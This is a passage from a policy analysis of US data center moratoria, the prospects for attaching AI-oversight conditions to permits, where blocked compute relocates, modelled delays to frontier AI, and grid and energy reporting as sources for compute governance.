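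Neither threshold has much to do with what a site can train. On the H100 figures given earlier, a 49-megawatt data center, just too small for the order to cover, could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 83 days. A 20-megawatt site would need about 200 days, and newer chips would be several times faster. Megawatts are a sensible measure for a rule about the grid, but a developer could stay below either threshold and still train a model that counts as a frontier model under New York's own RAISE Act.

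The exemptions depend on what the computers are used for, and the order's may be looser than the bill's. The bill exempts only research sites under public control, while the order exempts any facility "primarily used" for research, although DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) treats the two exemptions as similar. Davis Polk's examples of research under the order include quantum computing and biomedical work. An AI company could try to argue that a cluster used to develop new models does research too. The argument might well fail, since Foley & Lardner describe the exemption as covering "specified research". If it succeeded, a frontier training site would be exempt from the moratorium, while an ordinary cloud data center of the same size would not.

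### Maine, Washington and local governments

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped large projects for 18 months, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Her objection was that the bill made no exception for projects with "strong local support from its host community and region" (Tom's Hardware, *New York enacts one year data center ban*). Campbell reports that at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium by late October.

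Washington Governor Bob Ferguson has chosen to regulate data centers without a moratorium. On November 30 he said he wanted the state to adopt the country's most comprehensive data center rules in its next legislative session. He also plans to end a tax break worth $25 million a year, which he called essentially the last one for data centers. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) lists the policies under discussion, which would make data centers pay for power in a way that protects other customers, tighten water standards, require reports on electricity and water, and forbid public agencies to sign nondisclosure agreements about projects.

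A similar Washington bill failed in the state Senate earlier in 2026 after heavy lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Environmental and economic justice groups now want a three-year moratorium on all new data center construction.

Most of the measures that have actually stopped data center construction have been local. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, published in August 2026, cites a count by the news outlet Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. By then, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026), at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures were pauses to give officials time to write standards. Courts have often accepted such pauses if they are temporary and have a planning purpose. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that building moratoria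 around Lake Tahoe, which lasted 32 months in total, were not automatically a taking of the owners' property.

A county needs a state law that gives it the power to impose a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium and dropped it after developers sued, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. In Angelina County, also in Texas, the county's chief elected official told residents that state legislators had deliberately left counties without authority to stop development. The AI Now Institute favors statewide moratoria and objects to local ones because a data center can raise bills across a utility's whole territory, and a county that refuses it may only push it into a neighboring county.

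State data center bills have also become less likely to offer incentives. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, counted 473 before the 2026 legislatures. About 54 of them, or 11 percent, offered or raised incentives, compared with about 98 of 308 bills, or 32 percent, from the previous few years. The two sets cover different lengths of time, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the number of incentive bills also fell by almost half while the total rose. Some of the newer ones would pay for measures that opponents might welcome, such as capturing waste heat.

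Few of these bills have become law. Bernard found 47 enacted bills and adopted resolutions by the end of July 2026. Of these, 16 imposed new regulations on data centers, 9 cut existing incentives and 12 ordered studies or data collection. The only two that raised incentives dated from April 2025. Bernard observes that objections to AI itself motivate many local activists but are "almost entirely absent" from state bills.

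### Could a permit include conditions about AI?

No data center permit or moratorium in force appears to include a condition about the risks of AI models. New York's impact statement will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The legislature's bill adds topics such as farmland and electronic waste but does not mention models. A pending siting bill, New Jersey Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026), likewise covers land, energy, water and the environment. One of the more than 530 local laws may be an exception, but no prominent one has emerged. The best-known proposal to link data center restrictions to AI model risks is a federal moratorium bill.

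A county or state could still try to make a data center permit conditional on the operator's promise to register the cluster (including its number of chips and peak speed), meet a security standard that protects model weights from theft, and disclose any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A county would probably lack the authority to attach most compute governance conditions to a data center permit. Local governments have only the powers that their state gives them, and zoning power concerns the use of land. In *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988), New York's highest court held that zoning conditions must relate to the property and may not regulate the details of how a business operates. A limit on fan noise easily meets that test, but a duty to disclose training runs looks like regulation of the business. A chip registration requirement has a better chance if the county asks for the number of chips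 as evidence of the site's power draw and heat output, though the county could request those figures directly.

State environmental agencies are similarly limited to the conditions their statutes allow. A state legislature has much broader authority to legislate for public safety, and it could write AI conditions into a permitting law. It would still have to explain why it chose permits when SB 53 and the RAISE Act already regulate developers directly. Permits offer a strong sanction, because the state can keep a data center from opening. But a permit condition in New York would have no effect on a model trained in Texas, while the RAISE Act can apply to the model's developer wherever the chips are.

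#### The link to local harm

Conditions on permits usually have to address a harm that the project causes. The US Supreme Court applies a strict version of this rule when a condition requires an owner to give up land or money. Under *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the demand must have an "essential nexus" to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. In 2013 the Court extended the test to demands for money, and in 2024 to conditions imposed by legislation. If a county made New York's suggested $1 million per megawatt compulsory, a developer could demand that the county identify local harms that justify the amount. The figure is easier to defend as guidance for voluntary negotiations.

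A duty to report information does not take land or money, so the strict test may not apply. If it doesn't, courts would ask under state law whether the condition was reasonable and related to the land. A developer could also argue that details of its training runs are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has recognized as property, or that forced publication violates its right to free speech. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce both problems, but neighbors would not see the reports.

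The bigger difficulty is that the harm from a dangerous model isn't local. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, the residents next to the data center would be in no more danger than people a thousand miles away. The same is true of stolen model weights, which a thief can run anywhere. A county could more plausibly argue that a site holding valuable models might attract intruders or saboteurs and so burden the local police and fire service. That argument would support conditions on fences, guards and emergency plans, but it would do little to justify rules on who may copy the weights over a network.

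The grid connection is the most promising exception. In a training run, thousands of chips can start and stop together, and the resulting swings in demand affect the utility's other customers. A utility therefore has an ordinary engineering reason to ask whether a site will train models and to require notice before a large run. Texas already has a legal basis for collecting information from large customers. Its Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires customers with loads of 75 megawatts or more to make disclosures and to cut power use when needed, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Under a rule on training loads, the utility would learn when a run started and how much power it drew, but not what the model could do. This information would help with AI oversight only if the utility were free to share it with an AI regulator.

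#### Preemption and expertise

State or federal law could override even a well-designed local condition. SB 53 bars California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a California county could not put such rules in a permit. A state can avoid this problem by writing AI conditions into its own permitting law, but Congress can override those conditions. Out-of-state companies might also argue that the conditions interfere with interstate commerce. That argument would be weak if the state treated all companies alike, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states.

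A planning department that made AI safety testing a permit condition would have to check compliance. It can hire an acoustics consultant to measure noise at the property line, but it has no comparable way to check whether a developer has tested a model properly. Even specialists disagree about which tests would be adequate. The department could require a certificate from an outside auditor, but in practice its staff would only be confirming that the certificate existed. State environmental and utility agencies are better funded, but they also hire for expertise in fields such as power generation and groundwater, not AI. If hundreds of counties wrote their own standards, developers would probably build in counties that had none rather than reconcile the differences.

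#### A lasting permit for a changing site

Zoning approvals generally stay with the land, while the chips, tenants and models inside the building keep changing. The applicant is often a property developer that may not yet know who will rent the space. By the time the site opens, a security standard in the permit may be years old.

A data center's computing capacity can increase quickly without any change to the building. A 100-megawatt site filled with H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 40 days. If the operator later replaced them with chips that did four times as much computing per watt, the same run would take about 10 days. The site would still draw 100 megawatts, so officials would have no reason to review a permit based on power, water and noise. A cap on the number of chips wouldn't reveal the change either. A company could also divide one training run among several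 sites, each with a permit from a different county.

Officials could write a permit condition that requires a report on every future training run, but they would have to enforce it for decades against tenants who had no part in the original agreement. Updating it would be hard, because owners who have built in reliance on a permit often acquire a legal right to keep its terms. Renewable permits fit the problem better. Large sources of air pollution already need operating permits that last at most five years, and a legislature could create a similar license for computing clusters. That would amount to a new AI licensing system, in which the data center permit would mainly serve to identify where the clusters are.

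States have more freedom when they grant tax breaks. A company has no general right to a tax break, so a legislature could offer one only to data centers whose tenants register their clusters and report large training runs. The state could renew the terms every few years without having to show that a model might harm the neighbors. A company could avoid the conditions by declining the tax break, which limits how much this approach could achieve. The option is also disappearing as states withdraw their incentives. Washington would give up most of this leverage by ending its last tax break, and none of the policies Sundberg lists would use that leverage before the tax break ends.

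## Where computing goes when a site is refused

When a county refuses a data center, the developer usually still has its customers, its financing and its order for chips. It can give up, wait, build elsewhere, split the project into smaller sites or generate its own electricity. The choice matters for compute governance because some of these options leave regulators with less information about the chips, or less power over them, than approval would have.

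### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs (The Next Web, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*). Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026. The tracker's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

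These figures need discounting. 10a Labs sells the detailed versions of its reports, and companies have more reason to buy them if opposition looks like a serious business risk. The headline number also combines blocked and delayed projects. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated them, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same split held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion in projects and delayed the rest.

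Some of those projects might never have gone ahead anyway. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters on data center moratoria, cites one former Google grid engineer's rough estimate that there are five to ten times as many speculative requests for grid connections as real data centers. It also cites a former Meta energy director, who describes companies proposing the same project to several utilities at once. If that is common, many refusals only determine which candidate site is used.

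When a data center project is canceled, the chips meant for it still exist or soon will. Whether total compute falls depends on which is scarcer, chips or sites with power. In the introduction to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, the editor Meris Lutz writes that projected growth in electricity demand far outstrips the supply of chips. If so, another site will probably take the chips, and total compute will hardly change. If powered sites are scarcer, the chips sit unused until a site is ready, or the manufacturer sells fewer of them.

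A delay sets the developer back less than its length suggests, because the building can open with newer and faster chips. An AI regulator learns nothing from a delayed or cancelled project, since nobody can inspect a cluster that doesn't exist. A delay does give regulators more time, but this helps only if they have a use for it.

### The next county or the next state

The AI Now Institute has warned that refusing a data center may only push it into the next county, and in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* it extends that warning to states. Its example is a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line, for which it cites a news report on a $20 billion data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is building in Mississippi. The new site is in Southaven, a suburb of Memphis, so many of the people who objected still breathe the same air.

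The institute wants a national moratorium, and this example helps its case, but opposition may not have caused the move. xAI kept its existing data centers in Memphis, so Southaven may be an expansion that would have happened anyway, on a site with convenient land and power.

xAI's move across the Tennessee-Mississippi border changed which state agency issues the air permit but made almost no difference to AI oversight. The company has the same duties under California's SB 53 in either state, and neither Tennessee nor Mississippi regulates frontier training. The move matters more for rules that states might try later. If Tennessee made permits conditional on registering a cluster, a developer could avoid the condition by moving a few miles into Mississippi and keep the same workforce.

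Developers can also add buildings to a campus that already has its approvals. *Resolved* points out that this makes a halt limited to new sites easy to evade, and that most near-term growth comes from adding modular blocks of servers to existing campuses. This kind of displacement harms oversight the least because officials already know where the site is and who owns it, although an old permit may give them no say over how the new buildings are used.

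### Smaller linked sites

A developer can spread a training run over several data centers. The usual method divides the training data among groups of chips. Each group calculates how the model should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. This exchange takes a fraction of a second inside one building but longer between distant ones, so engineers exchange results less often or compress them, and some chip time is wasted.

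Frontier developers have a reason to link computing clusters even if nobody objects to their buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, a larger run will need more chips working at once, so developers must build clusters faster or link more of them.

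Developers could also avoid a size threshold by splitting a project across linked sites, though this would have little effect on oversight of the developers themselves. Two 49-megawatt data centers would each be too small for New York's order, but together they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six weeks on the H100 figures used earlier. A rule that registered only large sites would miss both unless it counted linked facilities together, as the federal remote-access rule does. SB 53 would still apply, because its threshold is based on the operations used to develop the model.

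### Behind-the-meter power

A data center with its own generators doesn't need the utility's permission to switch on, so opponents can't bargain at rate hearings or over the grid connection. Regulators also lose access to the utility's meter readings, which could otherwise show when a large training run starts.

Federal regulators have started to address part of this gap. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, told the major grid operators that their rules for large loads appeared inadequate. According to Utility Dive, the operators must address five matters, including data centers that sit beside a power plant or generate their own electricity. These orders can apply to a site that keeps a grid connection for backup. *Resolved* argues that even a federal law that works through grid connections might not cover a fully self-powered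 site that does all its business in one state.

The gas turbines at such a site still need an air permit, and the company states in its application how much power they can produce. So the environmental agency would have a record of the site's maximum demand, and the neighbors could ask for a hearing. Nobody outside the company would see the daily readings, so officials would know roughly how large a training run the site could support, but not whether one was under way.

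### Singapore and its neighbors

Singapore's government paused approvals of new data centers in 2019 because land and electricity were short. By 2020, data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity. In 2022 the government ended the pause and began a competition in which applicants had to meet efficiency standards. The first round awarded four operators about 80 megawatts in total.

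Developers built in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and to a lesser extent on the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 megawatts, including sites under construction or firmly planned.

Singapore's pause can explain only part of Johor's growth. Johor has cheaper land and power, and Malaysia courted the industry. Most of the boom also came after 2022, when demand for AI grew rapidly and Singapore was approving projects again, though slowly. Still, Singapore ended up with tight control over a small amount of new capacity, while much more was built outside its jurisdiction.

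Malaysia has also been a weak point for tracking chips. Stewart (2026), in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia to China. This shows the risk of computing moving to a country where officials can't account for every shipment, though it doesn't implicate Johor's data centers and the smuggling may have nothing to do with Singapore's pause.

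### The Gulf as a destination and a target

The Gulf states are the most prominent foreign option for American developers. *Resolved* puts the price of electricity there at 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as the largest outside the United States. Local opposition in the United States probably had little to do with that project. The American and Emirati governments announced it in May 2025, before most of the U.S. moratoria, and cheap power and state money are reason enough to build there.

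The region has become more dangerous since then. On March 7, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened technology sites in a video showing Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion project in the Emirates.

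The US government would know about many of the chips at a Gulf campus, because since 2023 it has required licenses to export advanced chips there. It can attach security conditions to those licenses, and an American developer would still have its duties under US state law. But once the chips arrived, the government would have much less control than it would over a site in Ohio. American officials could not inspect the building or shut it down without the host government's help, and an attack could force staff to leave behind machines that hold model weights.

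*Resolved* also relays the argument for building in the Gulf that American grids are already short of capacity, so allied sites add to the West's compute instead of just relocating it. If that is right, a refusal in Ohio may have little to do with a new campus in Abu Dhabi.

The overall distribution of chips does not yet show computing leaving the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Because these shares are cumulative, they change slowly and could hide a recent shift.

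### An illustration of the delay to frontier AI

The calculation below illustrates how long frontier models might be delayed if opposition slowed the growth of compute and there were too few other sites to make up for it. It is not a forecast, and it assumes a much larger slowdown than anyone has observed.

Developers improve models by using more training compute and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 4- to 6-fold.

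The estimate for algorithms comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b.

The number k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training method. The estimates are k ≈ 0.168 and a rise in b of about 0.297 a year at the frontier. On these estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

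The two growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. At present rates, a year of progress amounts to

ln 5 + ln 6 = 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40.

If compute grew only 2-fold a year, the total would fall to ln 2 + ln 6 = 0.69 + 1.79 = 2.48. Progress that now takes 12 months would then take

12 × 3.40 / 2.48 ≈ 16 months.

If training compute stopped growing, only the 1.79 from algorithms would remain, and 12 months of progress would take about 23 months (12 × 3.40 / 1.79).

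The result is similar on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues find that frontier models gained 0.55 units a year and would have gained about 0.3 if training compute had stayed fixed. At that slower rate, a year's progress would take about 22 months. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, which would put the figure at 15 to 20 months.

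The uncertainty is much wider than this agreement suggests. The three Llama generations give very different values of k, and the range for yearly algorithmic gains is 1-fold to 50-fold. If compute growth stopped completely, 12 months of progress would take only 17 months at 50-fold, while at 1-fold progress would end because algorithms would contribute nothing.

Twenty-three months may also be too short. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. With compute fixed, developers would never reach the scale at which those algorithms help most. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between.

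### Research on algorithms also needs compute

The calculation so far assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time.

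In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on experimental compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. After an adjustment period of some months, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving the exponential growth rate of both, from 5-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, also halves the rate of progress. If growth fell to 2-fold a year, 12 months of progress would take 12 × ln 5 / ln 2 ≈ 28 months.

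| Yearly growth in compute | Time for 12 months of progress if algorithms improve as before | Time if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (current) | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | 15 months | 21 months |
| 2-fold | 16 months | 28 months |
| None | 23 months | No fixed figure; progress keeps slowing |

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as the model requires. They don't consider this result decisive, and the test didn't cover the more important link between experimental compute and better algorithms. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts progress by about 45 percent, so researchers would make up for little of the lost compute.

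Their result depends on ruling out a future in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. Recent evidence makes that harder to rule out. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

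*METR Time Horizons*, another forum essay, similarly concludes from progress in 2024 and 2025 that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Models improved faster in those years although compute grew no faster than before, mainly because developers learned to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

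(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With research compute fixed, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double its pace. AI systems could supply that labor, but they also run on chips. If this account is right, a shortage of data centers would slow frontier AI mainly by limiting experiments, and less by leaving the final training run short of chips. The right-hand column of the table would then be more accurate than the middle one, though AI labor would lower its figures somewhat.

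A one-time loss of compute would have a far smaller effect than any slowdown in the table. Suppose opponents permanently removed a tenth of the compute that developers would otherwise have, and growth then continued at 5-fold a year. The loss would be ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.105. Developers would fall behind by 12 × 0.105 / 3.40 months, or about 11 days, if algorithms improved as before, and by about 24 days if algorithms slowed with compute. Opponents would have to hold down the growth of compute year after year to delay frontier AI by months.

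### Chips that companies already have

Developers can also protect their largest training runs from a shortage by moving chips from inference, which means serving fewer paying customers, or from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training uses a tenth of research compute. On that assumption, a company with no new chips could keep its training runs growing 5-fold a year for ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years, but by then it would have no chips left for experiments.

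A third source of compute is chips that others already have. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably lies outside the leading frontier developers, though their share has been growing. These developers can rent or buy more of it while construction slows, so frontier training might stay on schedule even if total compute falls behind.

That reserve is limited, and developers may exhaust it even without opposition. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the 5-fold pace of frontier training compute. Frontier developers can't increase their share of the world's chips forever. Once they hold most of them, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total, which would put them in the 2.5-fold row of the table. Any delay due to opposition should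 be measured from that slower path, so that it doesn't include a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much room each company has to reallocate its chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how five leading developers use their compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own account of how it allocates compute. If other developers published comparable data, researchers could see whether developers protect training when data center sites are scarce.

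### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest training runs may also need less compute than many people assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which responded to an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on frontier development and included data on how Anthropic's models have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

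The pseudonymous *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs about 45 megawatts, and the leading developers already have access to many sites of that size. Residents who stop a 500-megawatt campus are therefore unlikely to stop any particular frontier model. They may reduce the compute available for experiments and for serving users, since most of a large campus would be used for those purposes.

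The disclosure also raises a problem for compute thresholds. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded it, but a company that trained only models below the threshold would not, however capable they were.

backslashN calls the figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on tracking large clusters. The less compute a capable model needs, the more sites can train one without anyone noticing. Nesov thinks the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and suspects that a model as capable as Fable would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods. If so, tracking clusters can still work for the most capable models, but smaller linked sites and unregistered private power become more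 serious gaps than they would be if every frontier model needed a gigawatt campus.

### Who gets the compute when sites are scarce

When powered sites are scarce, companies that already have them can charge more or keep the capacity for themselves. *Resolved* argues that scarce compute goes to whoever can pay the most, such as the military, the largest cloud companies and big financial firms. The largest developers can also more easily pay for private power plants, lawyers and community benefits, and they can negotiate in several states at once. A startup or a university with one planned site has fewer alternatives if a county refuses the site.

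Local opposition plausibly contributes to the industry's concentration, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Frontier training is so expensive that a few companies would dominate it even if every county welcomed data centers. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share of compute to rise because their revenue and funding are growing quickly. Opposition could add to that trend without being its main cause.

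Concentration would also reduce the delay to frontier AI. If the price of compute rises, smaller buyers drop out first, and they mostly run ordinary business software or modest models. The companies training the most capable models would be among the last to cut back. A 10 percent shortage of compute might then reduce frontier training by much less than 10 percent.

Regulators can identify and inspect a few very large developers more easily than dozens of smaller ones. The larger developers are also more likely to face the full duties of the California and New York laws. But they have more money for lobbying, and their size makes a government more reluctant to stop a model that much of the economy depends on. Academic and nonprofit researchers who test frontier models also need compute, and they would be bidding for it against the companies whose models they want to examine.

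## Energy and water reporting as a source for AI oversight

Energy agencies and grid operators are building records of where large data centers are and how much electricity and water they use. An AI regulator could use them to find unreported clusters or to check what developers report about their training runs, although the records were not designed for AI oversight. Most of the American records are new or still proposals, and the dispute over household bills is one of the main reasons for them.

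### The proposed federal survey

The United States has no official measurement of its data centers' electricity use, so Smith and colleagues had to estimate it from equipment shipments. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed collecting the data from operators. Its Form EIA-872 would be an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT design capacity, which includes servers and network equipment but not cooling.

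Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours, and would start in 2027 by collecting 2026 data. EIA's notice describes the survey as covering energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but doesn't list any questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

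EIA's pilot studies give a better idea of the likely questions. In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots, for which it had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington State and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA listed the topics as annual electricity use, on-site generation, type of data center, year of construction, floor area, cooling, efficiency and "server metrics". Each company would get only some of the questions, depending on its location. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September and a mandatory national survey after that. The November notice is the legal step such a survey needs, although it does not use the word "mandatory".

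In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, Warren and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged EIA to collect hourly and peak consumption as well as the annual total, along with the prices that data centers pay. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later complained that the pilots were voluntary and that a company could satisfy them by reporting on a single site. Hourly data would be the most useful addition for AI oversight, but EIA's published topics include only annual consumption.

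Complaints about electricity bills probably sped up the survey, since the letter relied on the technology companies' promise to pay for their own power. But the survey had other causes too. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, is moving the agency's consumption surveys to a yearly cycle and has started similar pilots on graphite, vanadium and zirconium, which few voters worry about.

### The 50-megawatt registry

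The grid operator PJM has a more immediate need for a list of data centers. In August 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a plan under which new large customers that had not brought their own power supply would lose power first in a shortage. To identify these customers, PJM proposed a Large Load Registry. According to POWER Magazine, a large load would have a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one electrical site, including some affiliated facilities within a mile.

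According to a July summary by PJM (2026), the local utility or another power supplier registers the site. The entry describes the load and lists its location, connection point, size in megawatts, the date each stage enters service and any new generation that comes with it. Another PJM summary also lists backup generators and their fuel. Sites in service before June 2027 must be registered by March 1 of that year.

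The utility files the registry entry, so an AI regulator would have evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. A company could misdescribe its servers on a survey form, but it can't easily hide a 50-megawatt connection from the utility that built it.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, finding that its rules on cutting power intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC appears to have approved the registry. 商傳媒 describes it as approved, and Breslin (2026) expected a big change in how the grid tracks huge new users (*Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). The Energy Department supported the registry, telling FERC that an ability to "continuously track whether a project enters into service" would help assign the cost of new power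 plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

PJM narrowed public access to the registry while drafting the plan. In June, it intended to post the registry on its website. By August, it was offering the information to states, utilities and regulators, subject to confidentiality rules, according to the American Public Power Association. Neighbors lose more from this change than an AI regulator would, because a government agency can sign a confidentiality agreement. But PJM would still have to accept that an agency with no role in electricity counts as a regulator.

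Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, and PJM each sent FERC proposals for more technical rules on "computational loads" in November. NERC's version covers sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at more than 100 kilovolts. The concern is that many data centers might disconnect from the grid at once, as has happened in Northern Virginia. Engineers investigating such an event need readings taken at intervals of less than a second, and these are also the most likely to show what kind of work the chips were doing.

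### Bills in Congress and state rules

Two companion bills in Congress, both titled the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, would require broader environmental reports. Under the House bill, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June, operators of any AI data center above 50 megawatts, including a group of connected sites, would report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Senate bill lists energy and water use, local air pollution, noise, electronic waste and "performance per watt" among the reports' contents. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information.

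Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version of the bill would have created only a voluntary system. The new bill would let EPA fine an operator whose report is more than six months late, but it sets no amount. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of the House. Barragán sits on one of the two committees that received the bill.

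U.S. Senator Dick Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their monthly electricity and water use to state governments, along with any on-site generation and a five-year projection of their use. Companies planning to build or expand a site would also have to report. A town could request the report on its own data center, while the public would see regional totals. Federal agencies would collect the reports where a state had no program, and could fine a negligent operator $20,000 a day. The bill would also let a state require "such other information" as it wants, which is broad enough to include a count of AI chips.

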